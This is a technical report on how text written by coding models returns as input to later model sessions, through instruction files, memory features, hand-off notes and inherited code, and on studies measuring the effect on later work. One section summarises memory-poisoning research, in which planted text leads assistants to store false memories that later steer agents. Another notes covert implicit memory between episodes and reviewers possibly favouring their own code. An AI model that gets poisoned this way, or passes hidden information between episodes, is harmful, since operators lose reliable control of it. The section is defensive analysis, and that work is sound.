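# When a Model's Past Outputs Return as Its Inputs in Engineering Work

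## How a model's output becomes its input again

Engineers who build software with a large language model keep most of the text it produces, including code, design notes, tickets and commit messages. Later, a model given another task in the same project reads that text. It may be the same model, a newer version or another company's product. Programmers have always built on earlier programmers' work, but here the writer and the reader can be the same model, with the same tendencies and gaps in knowledge, and no memory of having written the text.

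In *Harness engineering*, Lopopolo (2026) describes an OpenAI team that started with an empty repository in August 2025 and had about a million lines five months later. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote every line, along with the tests, documentation and review comments. An agent is a language model with tools that let it open files, run commands and act on the results. People could review changes before they were merged but didn't have to, and over time the team handed almost all review to other agents.

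### Why a model keeps nothing

Models process text as tokens. A token can be a whole word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a single character. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb for English: one token is about four characters, and 100 tokens are about 75 words. A model generates its output one token at a time, choosing each based on the tokens before it. Many current models first work through the problem in reasoning tokens, which the user may never see, and then generate the answer.

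The context window is all the text a model can draw on while it generates, including the part of the response it has already produced. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory and distinguishes it from the training data, the far larger body of text from which the model learned. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists one million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2 and equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so a million tokens would be about 2,500 pages, enough to hold a small codebase whole. But accuracy and recall decline as the window fills, an effect known as context rot, so a coding agent does better to open only the files that look relevant. The agent or the software around it therefore selects which old text reaches the model.

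Outside the context window, a model has only its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, and developers freeze these before release. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out that praise or correction in a chat does not change them. So when a request ends, the model keeps no record of it. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes each request as "independent and stateless". A chat feels continuous because software supplies the conversation again with every new message. In the method described in Anthropic's *Working with messages*, the developer resends the full history each time. OpenAI can also store a conversation on its servers and attach it for the developer, but the earlier tokens are still input, and OpenAI bills them as such.

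Products with a memory feature work the same way. Every session of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, starts with a fresh context window. Anthropic says that knowledge carries over through instruction files that people write for the project and notes that Claude writes for itself. The software loads both when the next session starts. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a similar arrangement for developers, in which the model can write to a directory of files and read them back. In both cases, the memory is stored text that has no effect until it enters a context window.

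This could change with continual learning, in which a model would keep learning while it served users. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* contrasts this approach with today's frozen coding assistants. Some trace of old work could persist inside a model that kept learning, and much of the reasoning about files and contexts would then need revising.

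### Episodes, artifacts and re-entry

An episode is one run of a model, from when software fills its context until the run ends. An afternoon's coding session with hundreds of tool calls is one episode, as long as the context carries over from each step to the next. A session that starts fresh the next morning is a separate episode, and so is a parallel run by a second copy of the model.

The boundaries of an episode can be slightly unclear. In Claude Code, the main session can hand research to a subagent. Anthropic's *Context window* explains that the subagent works in its own context window and returns little more than a summary. The subagent's work is therefore a separate episode. When a long session nears its context limit, the software replaces the conversation with a summary and continues. This is still one episode because the run has not ended, but from then on the model works mostly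 from a summary of what it did.

An artifact is anything an episode leaves behind that a person or a model can read later, such as code, a design note, a ticket, a commit message, or a summary. Most artifacts are ordinary products of the work, but some are made specifically to be read later. Anthropic, for example, advises developers whose agents work across several sessions to design their "state artifacts" so that a new session can resume the work quickly.

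Re-entry is the return of model-written text to a model's context. Salem, Paverd and Abdelnabi (2026) call it reingestion in *Stateless Yet Not Forgetful* and give everyday examples. Someone has a coding assistant write a function, then days later asks for it to be refactored in a new session. A support chatbot's reply turns up, reworded, in a follow-up ticket. The person who brings the text back may not be the one who first asked for it, and the text may be partial, outdated or translated. Salem and colleagues concede that the overall frequency is hard to quantify. They argue only that nobody should assume it is zero, which seems a safe claim for a software project.

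### Earlier turns, artifacts and training data

People use the phrase "models consuming their own output" for three different things, and findings about one do not necessarily apply to the others.

The most familiar case is a conversation in which the model's earlier replies stay in its context. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked for code that grouped data with a method called UMAP and, a few turns later, asked for a different method, t-SNE. The model carried over a distance measure from its UMAP code, which introduced a bug. It wrote correct code when the earlier answer was left out of the context. An automated judge found carry-over of this general kind in about 14% of 729 responses by GPT-5.2. For the 96 responses that showed the three most common forms, the researchers replaced the model's earlier replies with unrelated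 text of the same length, and the problem disappeared in every case.

That rules out length alone as the cause, but it does not show that authorship matters, since unrelated text contains no mistake to copy. GPT-5.2 also had not written the earlier replies. They came from logs of other people's ChatGPT conversations, and GPT-5.2 received them where its own replies would normally appear. In one of the runs with unrelated text, it apologised for the "garbage" in "my earlier replies".

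Software labels each message in a conversation with a role, such as "user" or "assistant", but the label does not prove who wrote the message. OpenAI's *Create a conversation* describes assistant messages as "presumed to have been generated by the model", and Anthropic tells developers that they may write assistant turns themselves. Text that someone else places in the model's turn is called a prefill, and it reaches the model in the same form as the model's own turns.

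When a later episode reads an artifact, the text arrives as the contents of a file that a tool has opened or as something a user has pasted into a message, with no role label linking it to the model that wrote it. The words may be identical to those of an earlier turn, but if Huang's apology is representative, the difference in position could considerably affect how the model treats them.

Training on model output differs from reading it. A developer collects text that models have written and uses it to adjust the weights of a new model. Salem and colleagues cite research in which repeated rounds of such training degraded performance, reduced diversity and amplified biases. The effects reach every user of the new model, and deleting a file does not undo them. Reading an artifact does not change the weights. It affects one episode and whatever the model writes during it. The same text can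 be both read and trained on, for instance when a public repository ends up in a later model's training data, but one does not imply the other. OpenAI, for example, does not train on data sent through its API without the customer's explicit consent. From here on, this report covers text that a model reads, which means earlier turns and artifacts.

### The invoice parser

Suppose a company wants to read the invoices its suppliers send and enter them in its accounts. An engineer starts episode A with a short request and three sample invoices, all from American suppliers. Episode A produces a parser, which is a program that picks out the date, the supplier and the amounts, and a design note that explains it. The parser contains this function:

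```python
def parse_amount(text):
    # Amounts use a comma for thousands and a point for decimals.
    return Decimal(text.replace(",", ""))
```

The design note has a matching sentence: "Supplier amounts use a comma for thousands and a point for decimals, so the parser removes commas before conversion." The three samples used this format, but episode A had no information showing that other suppliers did. If a German supplier bills 1.250,00 euros, the accounts will show that it is owed 1.25 euros.

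Some weeks later an engineer, perhaps a different one, starts episode B and asks the model to extend the parser to credit notes. The model opens the parser and the design note, writes a new function that calls `parse_amount`, and submits the change with a short description. The model then receives the change for review in episode C.

| Episode | Text in its context | Relevant text missing from its context |
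|---|---|---|
| A | System instructions, the project's instruction file, the engineer's request, three sample invoices, and A's own reasoning, code and test results as they accumulate | Invoices from any other supplier |
| B | System instructions, the instruction file as it now stands, the request for credit notes, the parser, the design note, and B's own work so far | The request to A, the three samples, A's reasoning and test results |
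| C | System instructions, the instruction file, the request for a review, B's description, the changed lines with a few lines around them, and any file C opens | Everything missing from B's context, B's reasoning, and `parse_amount` itself unless C opens the parser |

The table slightly overstates what episode A retains, because whether a model's reasoning carries over from one turn to the next depends on the model. According to Anthropic, recent Opus, Sonnet and Fable models keep it by default, but the company's API removes it for older models and all Haiku models. With one of those, even the model in episode A could lose its record of why it chose the comma rule.

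The more serious gap for B is that the files don't record where their contents came from. The comment about commas could be a guess from three samples, a rule from the accounts department, or a correction an engineer made last week after a complaint, and it would read the same in each case. The design note agrees with the code but adds no independent support, because the same episode produced both from the same evidence.

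B also cannot tell from the text alone that a model wrote it, let alone which one. The project's version history might help if B looks at it, but it may well list the engineer whose account A was using. The company may also have moved to a newer model in the meantime, in which case A and B are not strictly the same model, even if the product has kept its name. C is one step further away. It sees B's description, which might read "reuses the existing amount parsing", and cannot tell from that how little the parsing was ever checked.

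If the engineer had asked B to review its own change before closing the session, there would have been no episode C. B would have reviewed the same changed lines with its earlier turns in view, under its own role label, and possibly with its reasoning still in the context.

### Four questions for the engineer

Episode B might have written a better amount function if it had started from nothing, or it might have made the same guess again. The useful test of whether inherited output harms the work is to compare what B did with what it would have done on top of someone else's code. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a case very close to the invoice parser. An agent made a faulty change to the way a Python library split its input into lines. It solved the next task when it started from the human developers'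 version, but when it started from its own version, it reused the faulty logic and failed. (The paper uses "episode" for a sequence of three tasks, not for a single run.) Lopopolo reports the same tendency across a whole product. Codex copied the patterns already in the repository, including poor ones, and for a while the team spent every Friday cleaning up.

A model cannot remember writing a text, so it can recognise the text as its own only from the writing itself. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a set of tests for language models, calls this task "amnesic authorship attribution". The model has to judge from statistical patterns in the writing, somewhat as a person might recognise an old painting of theirs by its style. Harm can occur whether or not the model recognises the text. For example, B can copy the comma rule without knowing where it came from.

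If C runs on the same model as B, it may be too lenient with B's code because the work is familiar, and the company may be getting less from its review step than it thinks. This could happen in at least two ways. C might identify the change as its own and favour it for that reason, or it might find the code clear and natural because it would have written the same thing. Hiding the author's name might help with the first problem but would do nothing about the second.

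Episodes could pass information to each other through the files beyond what the files openly state. Salem and colleagues call this implicit memory and have shown that people can induce it deliberately, though they do not claim that today's models do it unprompted. In the invoice parser example, the design note would carry something from A to B that an engineer reading it would miss.

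## Finding where model output returns in a project

The invoice parser's design note is easy to find because it sits next to the code. Other text from episode A could reach episode B through a ticket or a memory file on an engineer's laptop, and nobody would notice it by reading the repository. Anyone who wants to check or block re-entry first needs a list of the paths it takes.

### How much of the text a model wrote

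Several organisations published figures in 2026, each counting something different. Rojas (2026) reports in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* that agents started over 40% of the pull requests on GitHub in September, up from 17% in March. A pull request is a proposed change that others can review before it is added to the main code. The figure counts proposals of any size and does not measure lines of code. It would also exclude code that a person copied from a chatbot and submitted themselves.

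Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) puts the AI-generated share of Google's new code at 25% in 2024, 50% in the fall of 2025 and 75% in April 2026. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) points out that this is one company's code, which its engineers must approve, and that the share across the industry remains unmeasured. It also reports a survey by Sonar, a maker of code-checking tools, in which 1,149 respondents estimated that AI had generated or "significantly assisted" 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. That is a looser standard than Google's.

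Engineers would like to know how much of the text an episode reads came from a model, but the share of new code written by models isn't enough to determine this. A company could have models write most of its new code and still have a codebase that is mostly old and written by humans. But agents open the files near their task, and those may well be recent. In the repository that Lopopolo described, nearly all the text came from a model from the first day. For most projects, someone has to check the files to find out.

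### Working back from one session

The easiest way to start is to list every piece of text that entered a recent session's context and find out where each piece came from. In Claude Code, the `/context` command shows which instruction and memory files loaded. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* also describes a hook (a small program that runs at a fixed point in a session) that can log each instruction file as it loads and why it loaded. For Codex, OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* gives the location of the session logs. It also suggests asking Codex to list its sources, but a log is better evidence than Codex's answer, which is itself generated text.

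The log should cover the whole session because some inputs can load partway through. Claude Code, for instance, loads a subfolder's instruction file only when it reads a file in that subfolder. The session transcript should supply the rest of the log: files the agent opened, commands it ran, and tickets or web pages it fetched.

The next step is to list everything the agent can write to, including places outside the repository. An agent may post comments on tickets, save files in the user's home directory or call a memory tool. Other kinds of session may read destinations that this session never read, so the exercise is worth repeating for a code review and for any scheduled job.

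Each path needs five facts:

1. Who can write to it, including people outside the company and other programs.
2. Which episodes read it, and whether it loads automatically or only when a model opens it.
3. How long it lasts, counting copies and old versions.
4. What changes the text on the way, such as a summary, a formatting tool or a person's edits.
5. Whether authorship survives, meaning that a later reader could tell that a model wrote the text, and which model.

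The fourth fact is easy to underrate. Episode A's reasoning might have included "all three samples use commas, so I'll assume the rest do". Shortening this for the design note turned it into a statement about supplier amounts in general, though nobody edited it dishonestly.

### Instruction files

Coding agents load standing instructions before they begin a task. Codex looks for `AGENTS.md` in the user's home directory, then in each folder from the project's root down to the current one. It joins the files in that order, so the most specific comes last, and stops adding them when the total reaches a limit, by default 32 KiB (roughly 32,000 characters). Claude Code uses `CLAUDE.md` in a similar way, and reads `AGENTS.md` only if a `CLAUDE.md` imports or links to it. So two agents in the same repository may start with different instructions.

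A model may have written much of a project's `CLAUDE.md`, although Anthropic's documentation lists the user as its author. When a user runs the `/init` command, Claude examines the codebase and generates a first version, which can incorporate the project's existing rules for other coding tools. A user can also tell Claude to add an entry. *Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (Mishra-Sharma, 2026) describes a cosmology project in which Claude could edit the file as it worked, and so change the instructions for its later sessions.

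If the comma rule got into `CLAUDE.md`, episode B would probably give it more weight, because Claude Code delivers that file as a user message. A's guess would then arrive in the same role as the engineer's request, whereas the design note arrives as the contents of a file that B opened.

Labelling model-written text may not help either. Claude Code leaves out block-level HTML comments when it loads `CLAUDE.md`, and Anthropic recommends these comments for notes to human maintainers. If an engineer wrote "generated by `/init`, not checked" in one, colleagues would see the warning, but the model would see it only if it opened the file with its ordinary reading tool.

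### Memory features

Claude Code's auto memory is on by default. As it works, Claude saves notes about the user's preferences, corrections, project decisions and useful outside sources. It is supposed to skip anything it could work out from the code. Each project's notes go into their own folder in the user's home directory and stay on that machine. Each new session loads the first 200 lines or 25KB of an index, whichever comes first, and Claude opens individual notes as it needs them.

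These notes don't expire, but Claude Code deletes old session transcripts after a set period, so a note can outlast the transcript that would explain it. Recent versions add the time of writing to notes that have a metadata header, so readers can at least see how old a claim is.

Codex returns model output less directly, through a memory feature that is off by default, according to OpenAI's *Memories*. Once a user enables it, Codex waits for a conversation to go idle, extracts useful context in the background and consolidates the results into files in the home directory. Users can choose a model for extraction and one for consolidation, so the model that writes the memory may not be the one that did the work. OpenAI's *Chronicle* describes a related feature that builds memories from captures of the user's screen. A colleague's ticket could presumably get into memory just because the user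 had it open.

GitHub Copilot shares its memory among a repository's contributors. As GitHub (2026) explained in January, an agent that notices something useful calls a tool to store a short fact, a reason and citations to the supporting lines of code. At the start of a later session, the software adds the repository's most recent memories to the prompt. The prompt also includes an instruction to check the citations before relying on a fact. If the code contradicts the fact, the agent should store a correction, and if the code supports it, the agent should store the fact again to renew its date.

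According to GitHub's documentation, Copilot Memory creates facts only in sessions started by people with write access to the repository, but anyone who uses Copilot Memory there can receive them. Facts can come from pull requests that the project closed without merging. Unused facts disappear after 28 days.

GitHub tested the citation check by planting false memories that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or nonexistent lines. The agents consistently caught and corrected them. The comma rule would be harder to catch. A memory saying that supplier amounts use a comma for thousands would cite `parse_amount`, which does remove commas. The check compares the memory with the code, but both came from the same guess, so they would agree. Each successful use could also reset the 28-day timer, so the mistake might never expire.

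Removing a shared memory takes some care. In May, GitHub (2026) added a switch that stops Copilot from storing or reading a repository's facts, but it does not delete existing ones. Microsoft's guide for its code editor, *Use memory with agents in VS Code*, warns that asking the agent to forget a cloud memory only downvotes it. Permanent deletion requires the settings page. The editor also has an experimental option that keeps repository facts in a file called `.github/copilot-memories.jsonl`. An agent can include that file in a commit, and an organisation's memory policies on GitHub do not apply to it.

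Turning all of this off would have drawbacks. In GitHub's own comparison, developers merged 90% of the coding agent's pull requests with memory and 83% without it, though people can merge code that is wrong. *Turning Coding Sessions Into Shared Agent Memory* (Dolezal, 2026) covers 107 sessions in which Claude Code and Codex worked on a public software library without access to each other's findings. The agents relearned one build requirement in 59 of those sessions. Dolezal's employer, Dosu, sells shared memory for agents and so has an interest in that result. But Dolezal also checked notes saved in Dosu's product and found incorrect file paths and a claim that its citation did not support.

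### Notes from one agent to the next

Long projects don't fit in one context window, so developers have the model write notes in each session for later ones to use. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents that wrote a 100,000-line compiler over nearly 2,000 sessions. Each session began in a fresh working environment with no context. Carlini instructed the agents to maintain READMEs and progress files, and when stuck on a bug, they often kept a list of failed approaches. To claim a task, an agent wrote a text file naming the task, then removed the file when the work was finished.

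Carlini gave the agents no way to communicate except the shared repository. Git, the version-control program behind it, keeps old versions of everything, so the claims remain readable in the history after the agents removed them. Over two weeks the model took in 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million. That ratio doesn't measure re-entry, because much of the input would have been test output and repeated context. But the agents had no internet access and were building from scratch, so most of what they learned about the state of the compiler must have come from earlier sessions.

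Mishra-Sharma's project relied on a single progress file, `CHANGELOG.md`. A new session could begin with an instruction to read it and pick up the next task. The file recorded failed approaches and the reasons they failed, so that later sessions would not repeat them. This seems sensible, but it makes a wrong entry harder to discover than a bad line of code, which a test might expose. A session that reads "this approach does not work" has little reason to try it.

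An Anthropic engineer who had agents build whole applications compares two ways of handling a long conversation. Compaction replaces the conversation with a summary, while a reset clears the context and starts a fresh agent with a hand-off file. A search for files will find the hand-off file but not the compaction summary. The engineer needed resets with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and dropped them with Opus 4.5, so changing the model can change the inventory of places where output returns.

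The same project had a planner agent that turned a request of one to four sentences into a full product specification. One sentence about a video game maker became a specification with 16 features. Other agents then built from the specification, and the engineer kept detailed technical decisions out of it because he feared that errors would cascade into the code. Anyone who read it later could easily mistake the planner's ideas for the customer's requirements.

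### Text from outside the company

Some of the text that enters a project comes from outside it. Suppliers write the invoices that the parser reads, customers write the emails that support staff paste into tickets, and an agent may look up web pages written by anyone. Some of this text is also model output. Salem and colleagues cite an audit that found AI-generated content in 74.2% of 900,000 new web pages from April 2025. Once a model repeats an outsider's statement in a project note, a model in a later episode reads it as the project's own.

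An attacker can plant text that leads an assistant to save a false memory, which security researchers call memory poisoning. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) added such text to news articles, legal filings, code and other documents. Their attacker had no access to the memory store and took no part in later conversations. GPT-5.5 saved the false memory in up to 99.8% of cases, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 15 of 200 tests where the aim was to influence an agent's actions. When a later session retrieved a false memory, the agent took the action the attacker wanted in 60% to 89% of evaluations, depending on the model.

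Those rates are for a capable attacker, since the researchers used an automated search to refine the planted text. The false memories were also about users, not codebases. Results may well differ for repository facts, especially where a tool checks citations. Still, the differences between models are large enough that a company should test the one it uses.

Existing restrictions cover part of the problem. Copilot's write-access rule limits who can start a session that stores a fact, but not what the agent reads during that session. For example, a maintainer might ask the agent to investigate a ticket that quotes a stranger's email. Codex has a setting that keeps conversations out of memory if they used web search or connected outside tools. From OpenAI's description, this setting would not cover a supplier's file that an engineer had already saved in the repository.

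A security test can miss this if it resets the agent after every task. TinyFish notes in a commentary on assistant memory that AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks that hijack agents, excludes tasks repeated without a reset. A simple local test uses two sessions. The first session processes a sample invoice containing a harmless false statement. The tester then removes the invoice and checks whether the statement appears in the second session.

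### The inventory for the invoice parser

Suppose the company keeps the parser on GitHub, and its engineers use both Claude Code and Copilot with memory on. They also have a search index, which stores passages from project documents so that an agent can retrieve the relevant ones. The inventory might look like this:

| Path | Who can write | Which episodes read it | How long it lasts | What changes the text | Does authorship survive? |
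|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parser code and comments | Engineers, agents | B; C if it opens the file | Until someone edits it; old versions stay in Git | Formatting tools, later edits | Not in the text; Git names an account |
| Tests from episode A | Engineers, agents | B or C, if they open or run them | Same as the code | Later edits | Same as the code |
| Design note | Engineers, agents | B; any episode that opens it | Until someone deletes it; old versions stay in Git | A's reasoning shrinks to conclusions | Rarely |
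| Commit messages and change descriptions | Engineers, agents | C reads B's description; others may search the history | As long as the project's history | Engineers may combine or rewrite them when merging | Account name, sometimes a tool's label |
| `CLAUDE.md` | Engineers, Claude | Every Claude Code session in the project | Until someone edits it | `/init` condenses the codebase; loading strips some comments | Usually looks human |
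| Progress notes | Agents, engineers | The next session on the same task | Often longer than the task | Each session rewrites them | Rarely |
| Ticket for credit notes | Staff, agents; suppliers through pasted emails | B, if the request links to it | Often years | Pasting, summaries, translation | Shows who posted it, not who wrote it |
| Review thread | C, engineers | Any episode that responds to the review | As long as the pull request | Replies and edits | Usually an account name |
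| Search index | An indexing program that copies other paths | Any episode that searches it | Until the next update, even if the original has gone | Splits documents into passages | Often lost with the surrounding text |
| Conversation summary | The model in that episode | The rest of the same episode | Until the episode ends, unless someone saves it | Drops most of the detail | Yes, within the episode |
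| Claude Code auto memory | Claude, the engineer | Later sessions on the same machine | No expiry | Condenses the conversation; a long index loses its end | The folder suggests Claude; the source session may be unclear |
| Copilot Memory | Copilot, in sessions by people with write access | Copilot sessions by anyone with memory on, including reviews | 28 days without use; use can renew it | Reduces observations to one fact | The cited code survives, but not the evidence behind it |

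Someone who searches only the repository will miss the tickets, review threads, search index, conversation summaries and both products' memories. Git history is also easy to overlook because people tend to think of it as a record for humans, but an agent can search it with one command.

The tests and `CLAUDE.md` are easy to find but also easy to misread. In episode A, the model probably wrote a test confirming that "1,250.00" becomes 1250.00. The test passes, but like the design note, it adds no independent support for the comma rule. In `CLAUDE.md`, the same rule would look like a team decision.

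Home directories are a further problem because they differ between engineers. Two people can give the same model the same request on the same version of the code, and the model will start with different notes for each. Anyone comparing two runs should first copy those folders, or run both sessions with memory off.

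## Measuring what inherited code, documents and transcripts do to later work

If episode B gets credit notes wrong, the fault may lie in the parser it inherited from episode A, or credit notes may be hard. A single run can't separate these explanations, but a paired test can. The same agent does the same task twice, starting once from code that people wrote and once from code that the agent wrote in an earlier episode, and the same tests score both results. Because the task is equally hard each time, a difference that persists over many pairs must come from the starting code.

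Two research groups ran experiments of this kind in 2026, and both found that agents do worse when they build on agent-written code. The groups disagree about whether this is still true when that code passes its tests, which matters to a team that relies on its test suite.

### SWE-Maintain

Pan and colleagues released the SWE-Maintain benchmark in October 2026. They took 100 sequences of three changes from the histories of 50 Python projects and turned each change into a written task. The agent succeeds if its code passes tests it cannot see. Before using a sequence, they replayed the developers' changes in order and confirmed that the tests for earlier tasks kept passing, apart from a few that a later change deliberately made obsolete. If one of the remaining tests fails during the experiment, the agent's code must be the cause.

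The agent does the first task, then gets the second task twice, once starting from the developers' version of the first change and once starting from its own. The third task works the same way, with two earlier changes already in the code. Every run is a new episode, and only the repository carries over. The researchers tested five coding systems, including Claude Code and OpenHands, with two models each (GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash), which gave 1,996 pairs.

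When agents worked from their own code, their solve rate on the later tasks was 5.6 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 7.2). All ten combinations of system and model did worse. The average loss was 4.0 points on the second task and 7.2 on the third. To see how much of this could be chance, the researchers also compared the two sets of runs on the first task, where both start from identical code. There, the own-code runs scored 1.8 points higher.

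The 5.6 points reflect only whether the new task works. Maintainers also want old features to keep working, and when the tests for earlier tasks had to pass too, success fell from 33.6% to 19.6%. The best combination completed all three tasks with everything still working in only 24% of sequences.

The researchers then split the pairs by the state of the code the agent had left behind:

| State of the agent's own starting code | Pairs | All tests pass, starting from developers' code | All tests pass, starting from agent's code | Difference in points | Difference on the new task alone |
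|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −14.0 | −5.6 |
| Fails an earlier test | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −21.9 | −7.6 |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | +2.3 | −1.4 |
| Passes, and the next task is not already done | 619 | 54.3% | 57.0% | +2.7 | −1.1 |

About two-thirds of the agents' starting points already failed an earlier test. In 28% of these failures, the agent had produced no valid change, and in another 38% the code ran but gave wrong results. A further 26% involved missing or mismatched names, though some of these may have failed only because the agent chose a different interface than the developers did.

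Agents almost never repaired the broken code they inherited. They hadn't been asked to and couldn't see the failing tests, so much of the 21.9-point loss comes from how the researchers scored the runs. The 7.6-point loss on the new task is better evidence that starting from broken code makes later work harder. The loss was still 4.4 points when the inherited code's only problem was wrong results.

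When the inherited code passed every earlier test, Pan and colleagues found no measurable disadvantage. On the stricter measure, which includes the earlier tests, they estimate the difference at +2.7 points, with an interval from −0.5 to +6.1, and conclude that this rules out a loss larger than half a point. For the new task alone, the interval runs from −3.8 to +1.6, so a modest loss is still possible. The success rates from developers' code show that these were the easier cases, so the result may not extend to harder ones.

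### The python_unidiff case

The line-splitting fault mentioned earlier arose in python_unidiff, a library that reads diffs, a text format that lists the lines that changed between two versions of a file. In the first task, Claude Code with DeepSeek-V4-Flash had to add a helper that accepts a diff as a string. The library's existing parser expected an open file, which supplies one line at a time with its line ending attached. The developer had wrapped the string in `StringIO`, a standard Python class that makes a string behave like a file. The agent called `splitlines()`, which drops the line endings:

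```python
text = "first\nsecond\n"
list(StringIO(text))   # ['first\n', 'second\n']
text.splitlines()      # ['first', 'second']
```

The hidden tests failed, and the faulty helper stayed in the repository. The second task was to let the library's main class, `PatchSet`, accept strings directly. The agent used `StringIO` and passed when it started from the developer's code. When it started from its own code, it used `splitlines()` again, failed for the same reason, and left the old helper unchanged.

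In both runs the agent followed the convention it found in the file. It could write the correct version, and did when the existing code was correct. Nothing suggests that it favoured the faulty version because it had written it, and a person's faulty helper might have misled it just as badly. SWE-Maintain can't show whether authorship matters, because the developers' code is both human-written and known to pass. An experiment to isolate authorship would need another starting point, with the same fault in code from a different author.

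In a second case, the agent's code passed its tests but caused failures in a later task. The agent had to make a class work under Python 3 in parse_crontab, a library that interprets schedules for recurring jobs. The developer had defined replacements for two outdated names once, for the whole file, while the agent changed only the lines that its task exercised. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next one. By the third task, the file contained newer code from the project's history that relied on the developer's definitions, and 8 of 10 tests failed on the agent's version. The replay may exaggerate the problem, since in a live project whoever added the newer code would probably have run it and noticed the missing names.

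### CodeThread

In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026), Patel, Hou and colleagues present CodeThread, a method that turns a benchmark task into two steps. It starts from a repository with a known issue and tests for the fix. The researchers empty out the functions involved in the issue, keeping their names and parameters, and have a model describe what each one should do. An agent then fills in the functions. The same agent works on the issue twice, once with its own versions of the functions and once with the original human-written ones.

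A filter checks the agent's rewrite between the steps. The rewrite must pass all the tests for existing behaviour and still fail the tests for the issue, since otherwise the second step would already be done. Every agent-written starting point therefore passes the tests for existing behaviour, and SWE-Maintain showed no loss under that condition.

Patel and colleagues still found one for most combinations of model and benchmark. The table gives the percentage-point change in success when the agent built on its own code. The task counts for the first three benchmarks are worked out from the published percentages.

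| Benchmark | Tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 99 | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-Bench Multilingual | 32 | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 259 | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | 16 | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

The largest drop, 13.1 points, is one of the more reliable figures because it was measured on 259 tasks. The four exceptions, where agent code did as well or better, are weaker evidence than they appear. Claude's 6.2-point gain on FeatBench comes from a single task, as does GPT-5's gain on Multilingual. GPT-5's 12.5-point loss on FeatBench comes from only two tasks. Over all 406 tasks, GPT-5 solved as many on its own code as on human code, while Claude and MiniMax each solved 25 fewer and GLM solved 39 fewer. The average loss across the four models is about 5.5 points.

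To find out what went wrong, the researchers looked at the cases where only one of the two versions led to success. When the agent's rewrite had changed input validation or error handling, the odds that only the human version succeeded were 1.83 times as high. Standard measures of code quality, such as the length and complexity of the agent's functions, did not predict which version would lead to success.

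In one Python project, for example, the original function rejected a call with two lists as arguments, but the agent's version accepted it and still passed the existing tests. The next step was to edit a different function, and a test for that rejection then exposed the problem.

This accounts for only part of the loss. A model reviewed the 262 failures and attributed 54 of them (20.6%) to a difference in behaviour that the agent had introduced in the first step. Most of the others remain unexplained.

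### Why the studies might disagree

The difference between CodeThread's and SWE-Maintain's results is unlikely to be due to chance. In CodeThread, only one version led to success in 454 cases, and it was the human version in 292 of them. In SWE-Maintain's 619 pairs with passing code, only the developers' version led to success in 36 cases, and only the agent's did in 53. Many of CodeThread's cases are the same task attempted by different models, so they aren't fully independent, but the contrast is still large.

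Patel and colleagues found that the tasks that succeeded only on human code tended to be easier than those that succeeded only on agent code. This is evidence against the possibility that agent-written code causes trouble only when the next task is hard, which SWE-Maintain left open because its passing cases were relatively easy.

A model may also have seen the human code during training, possibly along with the fix, and a remembered fix would suit the original functions better than rewritten ones. This advantage could be larger in CodeThread because it uses well-known public benchmarks. If memorization were the main cause, though, losses should be biggest on SWE-Bench Verified, the oldest benchmark. The average loss there across the four models is 3.8 points, compared with 6.7 on SWE-Bench Pro.

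CodeThread and SWE-Maintain also differ in how much their later tasks involve inherited code. CodeThread's second task concerns functions that the agent has just rewritten, whereas 55 of SWE-Maintain's 200 later tasks don't depend on the earlier ones. Including those 55 tasks could have made a loss in SWE-Maintain look smaller. But Pan and colleagues found that an agent's earlier change was more likely to help when it touched functions that the next task needed, which makes this explanation less convincing.

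The kind of code the agent replaces seems more important. In SWE-Maintain, the developer and the agent respond to the same new request, and the typical developer change is 17 lines. In CodeThread, the agent reconstructs existing functions from a description. Those functions may handle odd inputs in ways that neither the description nor the tests cover, and a rewrite can lose that behaviour without anyone noticing. The link to input validation and error handling fits this explanation.

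SWE-Maintain's tests may also have been stricter, since they were written or chosen for the specific change the agent had made, while CodeThread relied on the project's existing tests. If so, both results could be right. Small additions with good tests may be a sound base for later work, while rewrites of established code may need more checking than the existing tests provide. The models differ too, and GPT-5's even result in CodeThread suggests that this could matter. Running the same models through both designs would help show whether it does.

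The invoice parser looks like a sound starting point by either study's standard, because it passes the tests that episode A wrote. If those tests included German invoices, the parser would fail and count among SWE-Maintain's failing starts.

### Instruction files written by models

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest equivalent of the paired test for documents. It tested coding agents on the same tasks with no instruction file, with a model-generated one, and, where the project had one, with the developers' own. The agents were Claude Code, Codex with two different models, and Qwen Code. 300 tasks came from well-known Python projects that had no instruction file, and 138 came from 12 less familiar projects that did.

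Model-written files lowered success by 0.5% on the first set and 2% on the second, differences that chance could easily produce. They also raised costs by 20% and 23%, respectively. The developers' files improved success by 2.4% over having no file, which could also be chance, but they did significantly better than the model-written files in a direct comparison (p = 0.038).

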